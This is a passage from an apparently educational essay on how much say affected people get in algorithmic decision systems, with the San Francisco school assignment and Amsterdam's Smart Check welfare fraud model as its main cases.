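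Checking the consequences is more promising, because it shows whether the variation in answers affects who gets a visit. Suppose the clinic's patients give values of k between 4 and 8, depending on the person and the day. The formula then puts the cut-off between 11% and 20%. No group of patients has a risk in that range, so the clinic visits the same 300 people whichever answer it uses and doesn't need a more exact one. If the answers ran from 7 to 11 instead, the cut-off could fall on either side of 10%, and visits for another 300 people would depend on whom the clinic had asked and when. It would then be worth showing patients the table, letting them discuss it and asking them again the following week.

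## Who sets the question: fixed menus, missing options and refusal

Patients shown the clinic's table of cut-offs can say which row they prefer, but not that the clinic should hire another nurse, or that they would rather have a lift to the surgery than a visit at home. The clinic could record every answer correctly and still not find out what patients most want. Some American school districts have had this problem on a large scale, because they ask families to rank schools and then let software assign places.

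### When every family gets its first choice

San Francisco introduced a system in 2011 that let families rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked. The software placed each child as high on the family's list as possible. When too many children wanted the same school, those in priority groups, such as younger siblings of current pupils, went first, and a lottery settled ties. The district hoped this would mix its classrooms and give everyone fairer access to good schools. Segregation increased instead, and in 2018 the school board voted to replace the system.

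Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that designers of school assignment systems based on families' rankings assume that families have fixed preferences among the schools on offer, that a ranking contains everything relevant a family wants, and that combining the rankings shows what is best for the whole community.

An invented example shows how the last two can fail. A district has two schools with 100 places each. Hillcrest is well taught, while Lowfield is short of teachers. Each school has 100 families living nearby, and all 200 want a well-taught school that their child can get to. The families near Lowfield have no cars, and there is no bus to Hillcrest, so they rank Lowfield first.

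| | Families who get their first choice | Children at a well-taught school |
|---|---|---|
| The district as it is | 200 | 100 |
| With a bus to Hillcrest | 100 | 100 |
| With more teachers at Lowfield | 200 | 200 |

At the start, every family gets its first choice and half the children are badly taught. If the district adds a bus, all 200 families rank Hillcrest first. In a lottery, the Lowfield families would win about half its places, but the share of first choices met would fall to 50%, so the system would appear to have got worse. Hiring teachers would fix the bad teaching, but the share of first choices met would stay at 100%. Families could not ask for a bus or more teachers by ranking the two schools.

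San Francisco's school district gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools. Most of these children got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools. Robertson and Salehi cite evidence that the city's schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, with access protected for local children, but families could not ask for this on the form they used to rank schools.

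### What the form costs families

In a later study, *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (2023), Robertson, Albiston and colleagues interviewed 23 parents in San Francisco and neighbouring Oakland, and four people who had helped families apply to schools. Filling in the form took some families much more effort than it took others. Parents found school tours the most useful source of information, but many couldn't leave work or find childcare. One single mother in Oakland took a week-long class on how to apply. Until recently, San Francisco parents also had to hand in their list of schools in person by a deadline.

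Parents who lacked information relied on friends and Facebook groups. One said the parents in these groups were "very biased", but that biased information was better than none. A family's ranking can therefore reflect a school's reputation among acquaintances more than the family's own knowledge of the school.

Rankings also don't include reasons. A district that sees few poor families applying to its strongest schools may assume the families haven't heard of these schools and send out brochures, when the families actually need transport. The interviews show that the same form can be easy for one family and very hard for another, but they can't show how common any of these problems are, because the researchers found parents through online groups, community organisations and personal referrals.

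Robertson and colleagues suggest letting families state how much they care about distance or language programmes instead of ranking schools. They also suggest that the district offer each family a shorter list, which would reduce the advantage of families with time to research schools but would also leave less choice. San Francisco planned to let families choose within zones, each drawn to reflect the city's diversity.

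In the invented district, asking about features would reveal that the Lowfield families want better teaching, which their rankings did not show. The district would still have to pay for it. Robertson and colleagues point out that spending on a better way of sharing out places leaves less money for better schools, and that choice does families little good unless they have at least one good option they can realistically use.

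Families could also help set the system's rules, such as the order of the priority groups. In 2014, Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, simulated a proposal to put local children ahead of those from under-served neighbourhoods. His results suggested the change would hinder fair access, and officials rejected it. Robertson and Salehi want parents to have simulation tools too, so they can see what a proposal would do and argue about it.

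### Letting people choose the objective

A family may care about other people's children as well as its own, but it can't express this in a ranking. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) proposes a way to include such concerns. Usually, a designer decides what the computer should maximise, such as the total benefit to everyone, and participants report only how much they value the things on offer. With this method, participants also report how much weight they give to other objectives. For each possible allocation, the computer combines each person's values and weights into one score, then picks the allocation with the highest total.

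The researchers work this out for people who dislike inequality. Each person's score is

score = own benefit − α × (average shortfall behind others) − β × (average lead over others)

Here α measures how much a person minds being worse off than others, and β how much they mind being better off. Suppose Leila and Omar share ten hours of tutoring. Leila gains 3 points from each hour and Omar gains 2. Both have an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1.

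| Aim | Hours for Leila and Omar | Leila's benefit | Omar's benefit | Total benefit | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total benefit | 10 and 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 21 |
| Highest total score | 4 and 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

Letting participants influence the objective lowers total benefit by 6 points and raises their combined score by 3. Shirali and colleagues call these the loss and the gain. They prove that the loss, as a share of total benefit, grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, however many people take part. But one person's benefit can still fall sharply. Leila's falls by more than half here, and the factor by which one person's benefit shrinks can, at worst, grow in proportion to the number of participants.

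The gain is less impressive than it sounds. The computer chooses whichever allocation scores highest by participants' stated views, so by that measure its choice can never do worse than the original. People also have a reason to exaggerate. If Omar didn't mind inequality and said so, he would get no tutoring, because Leila's dislike of it would be too weak to change the result. By claiming an α of 0.2, he gets six hours. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to encourage honest answers.

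A more basic limit is that somebody else chooses the list of objectives and the amount to be shared. Leila and Omar can ask for the ten hours to be divided more equally, but not for the total to be raised to twenty.

### What participants usually get to decide

Most projects let people decide far less than the objective. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 projects and counted what participants could influence.

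| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Involved participants in the user interface | 80 |
| Involved the same people more than once | 18 |
| Involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took their views on the model, its features, its objective or its cut-offs | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

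The zero may reflect how Delgado and colleagues searched. They looked for papers about designing AI systems, so a project whose participants talked the team out of using AI would probably not have appeared. The other figures are harder to attribute to the search. By this standard, the Pittsburgh food study gave its participants an unusual amount of influence because they shaped the rule itself, although none of them were pantry clients.

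In 74 of the projects, the project leaders chose who took part. One researcher interviewed admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. That may be true if the two hours improve the system. But some scholars use the term "pseudo-participation" for projects in which people can only pick from or comment on options that others have already chosen. A company can then present the result as something the public helped to design. Delgado and colleagues suggest judging how much say people had by asking why the project wanted participants, what was open to discussion, who took part and how.

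Newer evidence suggests that projects often leave out the people subject to a system's decisions. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 projects and found that researchers mostly recruited people who would use the system or who supplied and labelled its data. The researchers usually made the first approach, often through an organisation that already worked with the community. Kim and colleagues picked the projects to cover a variety of methods, so their counts don't show how common each practice is in the field.

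They also interviewed five researchers, three of whom said that algorithms they had built for nonprofits fell out of use after the handover. Funders rarely pay for maintenance, and a model can become useless when a nonprofit changes how it collects data. People may therefore spend many evenings helping to shape a system that the nonprofit later stops using.

Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers also record who declined to take part. A community may refuse because it is busy, or because a university has treated it badly before. If the published account mentions only those who agreed, readers can't tell whether the people most opposed to a system stayed away.

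### Amsterdam's welfare check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to screen applications for social assistance. Representatives of benefit recipients took part, and they told the city to stop. Dutch officials had already done serious harm with such tools. In a national scandal over childcare benefits, they wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

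The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes Amsterdam's old process for checking welfare applications. A caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and be right more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought up to 125 people might avoid debt collection.

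The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56.

In late 2021, the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. After further meetings, the council advised in March 2022 that the project "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control, and considered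 it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city removed age and some other variables and carried on, which dealt with the complaint about age but not with the council's advice against having the model at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported it, saying there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said they had wanted to know whether the model would be to their advantage or disadvantage, which was a reasonable question because the tool's main effect on an applicant is a possible investigation.

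### Bias in both directions

The team ran its first tests after receiving the council's advice. Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
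| Share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears to have treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality who had needed investigating. This removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

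The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. The cut-off was probably part of the problem, because more than half the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have reduced investigations, but the new bias would have been harder to fix.

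Accounts differ on the model's accuracy. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports found that it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The Lighthouse account is more convincing because it rests on pilot figures that the city supplied. But Lighthouse adds that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

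In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped Smart Check because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. The elected city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Screening went back to caseworkers, and the city's tests had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said her group had always called the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted benefits that kept up with the cost of living, less paperwork and less suspicion. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city against Smart Check, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but hadn't applied. That idea was outside the scope of the consultation, which was about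 how to detect errors in applications.

The city council abolished the Participation Council by repealing the regulation that had set it up, following a proposal made in December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). None of the accounts of Smart Check links the repeal to Smart Check. Later rules for an advisory council bar former members of the Participation Council from joining, including those who questioned Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The rules also bar anyone whose term on the advisory council has ended, so the aim may just be to bring in new people.

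### Elected bodies and affected people

Amsterdam's officials could argue that they were right not to give 15 unelected advisers the final say. *Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) argues more generally against involving more people in more decisions about AI. It holds that many such decisions don't need separate democratic approval, and that existing institutions already provide public control where it is needed. It adds that participation takes time and money, which can create injustices. Himmelreich would rather democratize the public bodies that already make and carry out decisions.

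Elected councils have a strong claim to decide on a tool like Smart Check. They answer to current recipients, taxpayers and people who may need benefits in future. They can also weigh a welfare model against other uses of the money, which participants in a design project rarely can. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, recalled discussing whether the city could instead have hired more staff for personal contact with residents.

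In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but argue that eight common objections to it are misconceptions and warn against dismissing the idea too soon.

Himmelreich wants to make elected bodies more democratic, and the Smart Check case suggests that this could mean giving them affected people's objections earlier. The city council had the authority to stop the project, but officials told its members about it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. IJmker felt that the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. The Participation Council had known about the plan for more than a year but had no power over it. The city council worked badly partly because it didn't hear the objections of affected people in time.

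Consultation does burden people who have little time. Parents with the least time found it hardest to rank schools, and a longer consultation would exclude even more of them. But organisers can pay people and involve a small group instead of everyone, as Winterthur did. Not listening can also waste an organisation's time. Amsterdam spent more than a year after the council's advice on a model that it then abandoned, partly because of the risk of discrimination that council members had raised.

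### When a veto makes sense

A veto protects whatever is already in place, so its effect depends on who suffers under the current arrangement. In the invented school district, the families near Hillcrest are decision subjects too, and with a veto they could block the bus. In San Francisco, some well-off families did resist efforts to open popular schools to others. Patients living near a donor had an advantage under the old American lung rule, and a veto would have let them keep it. When a rule allocates something scarce, any group with a veto can keep a share that others may need more.

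The case for a veto is much stronger when an organisation wants to impose a new burden on people who can't go elsewhere. People applying for social assistance can't choose a different city to apply to. They also had good reason to compare the model with the caseworkers carefully, because they would have suffered most from the mistakes of whichever the city used. A veto might still have had a downside, because the city tested the caseworkers' decisions for bias while it was developing the model and might never have done so without the project.

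A body that can veto a project must also represent the people the project affects. Van der Vliet said that everyone on the Participation Council opposed Smart Check, but none of the accounts mentions a survey of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. The members of such a body should be elected by benefit recipients or drawn by lot from among them. Even then, the body might reject a model that would have treated most applicants better.

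An individual right to refuse would be easier to grant. Amsterdam could have let any applicant ask for a caseworker, rather than the model, to screen their file. Every applicant would still have been screened, though the city would have had to make sure that caseworkers didn't treat the request as suspicious. But an opt-out protects only people who know about it, and it doesn't help those who object to the city using the model on anyone.

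For most public systems, a power to delay is probably better than an absolute veto. If a body representing the people affected advised against a project, officials would have to stop work until the elected council had read the advice, heard the officials' reply and voted in public. The council could still overrule the objection. Under such a rule, Amsterdam's councillors would have voted on Smart Check in 2022, about a year before they actually first heard of it.
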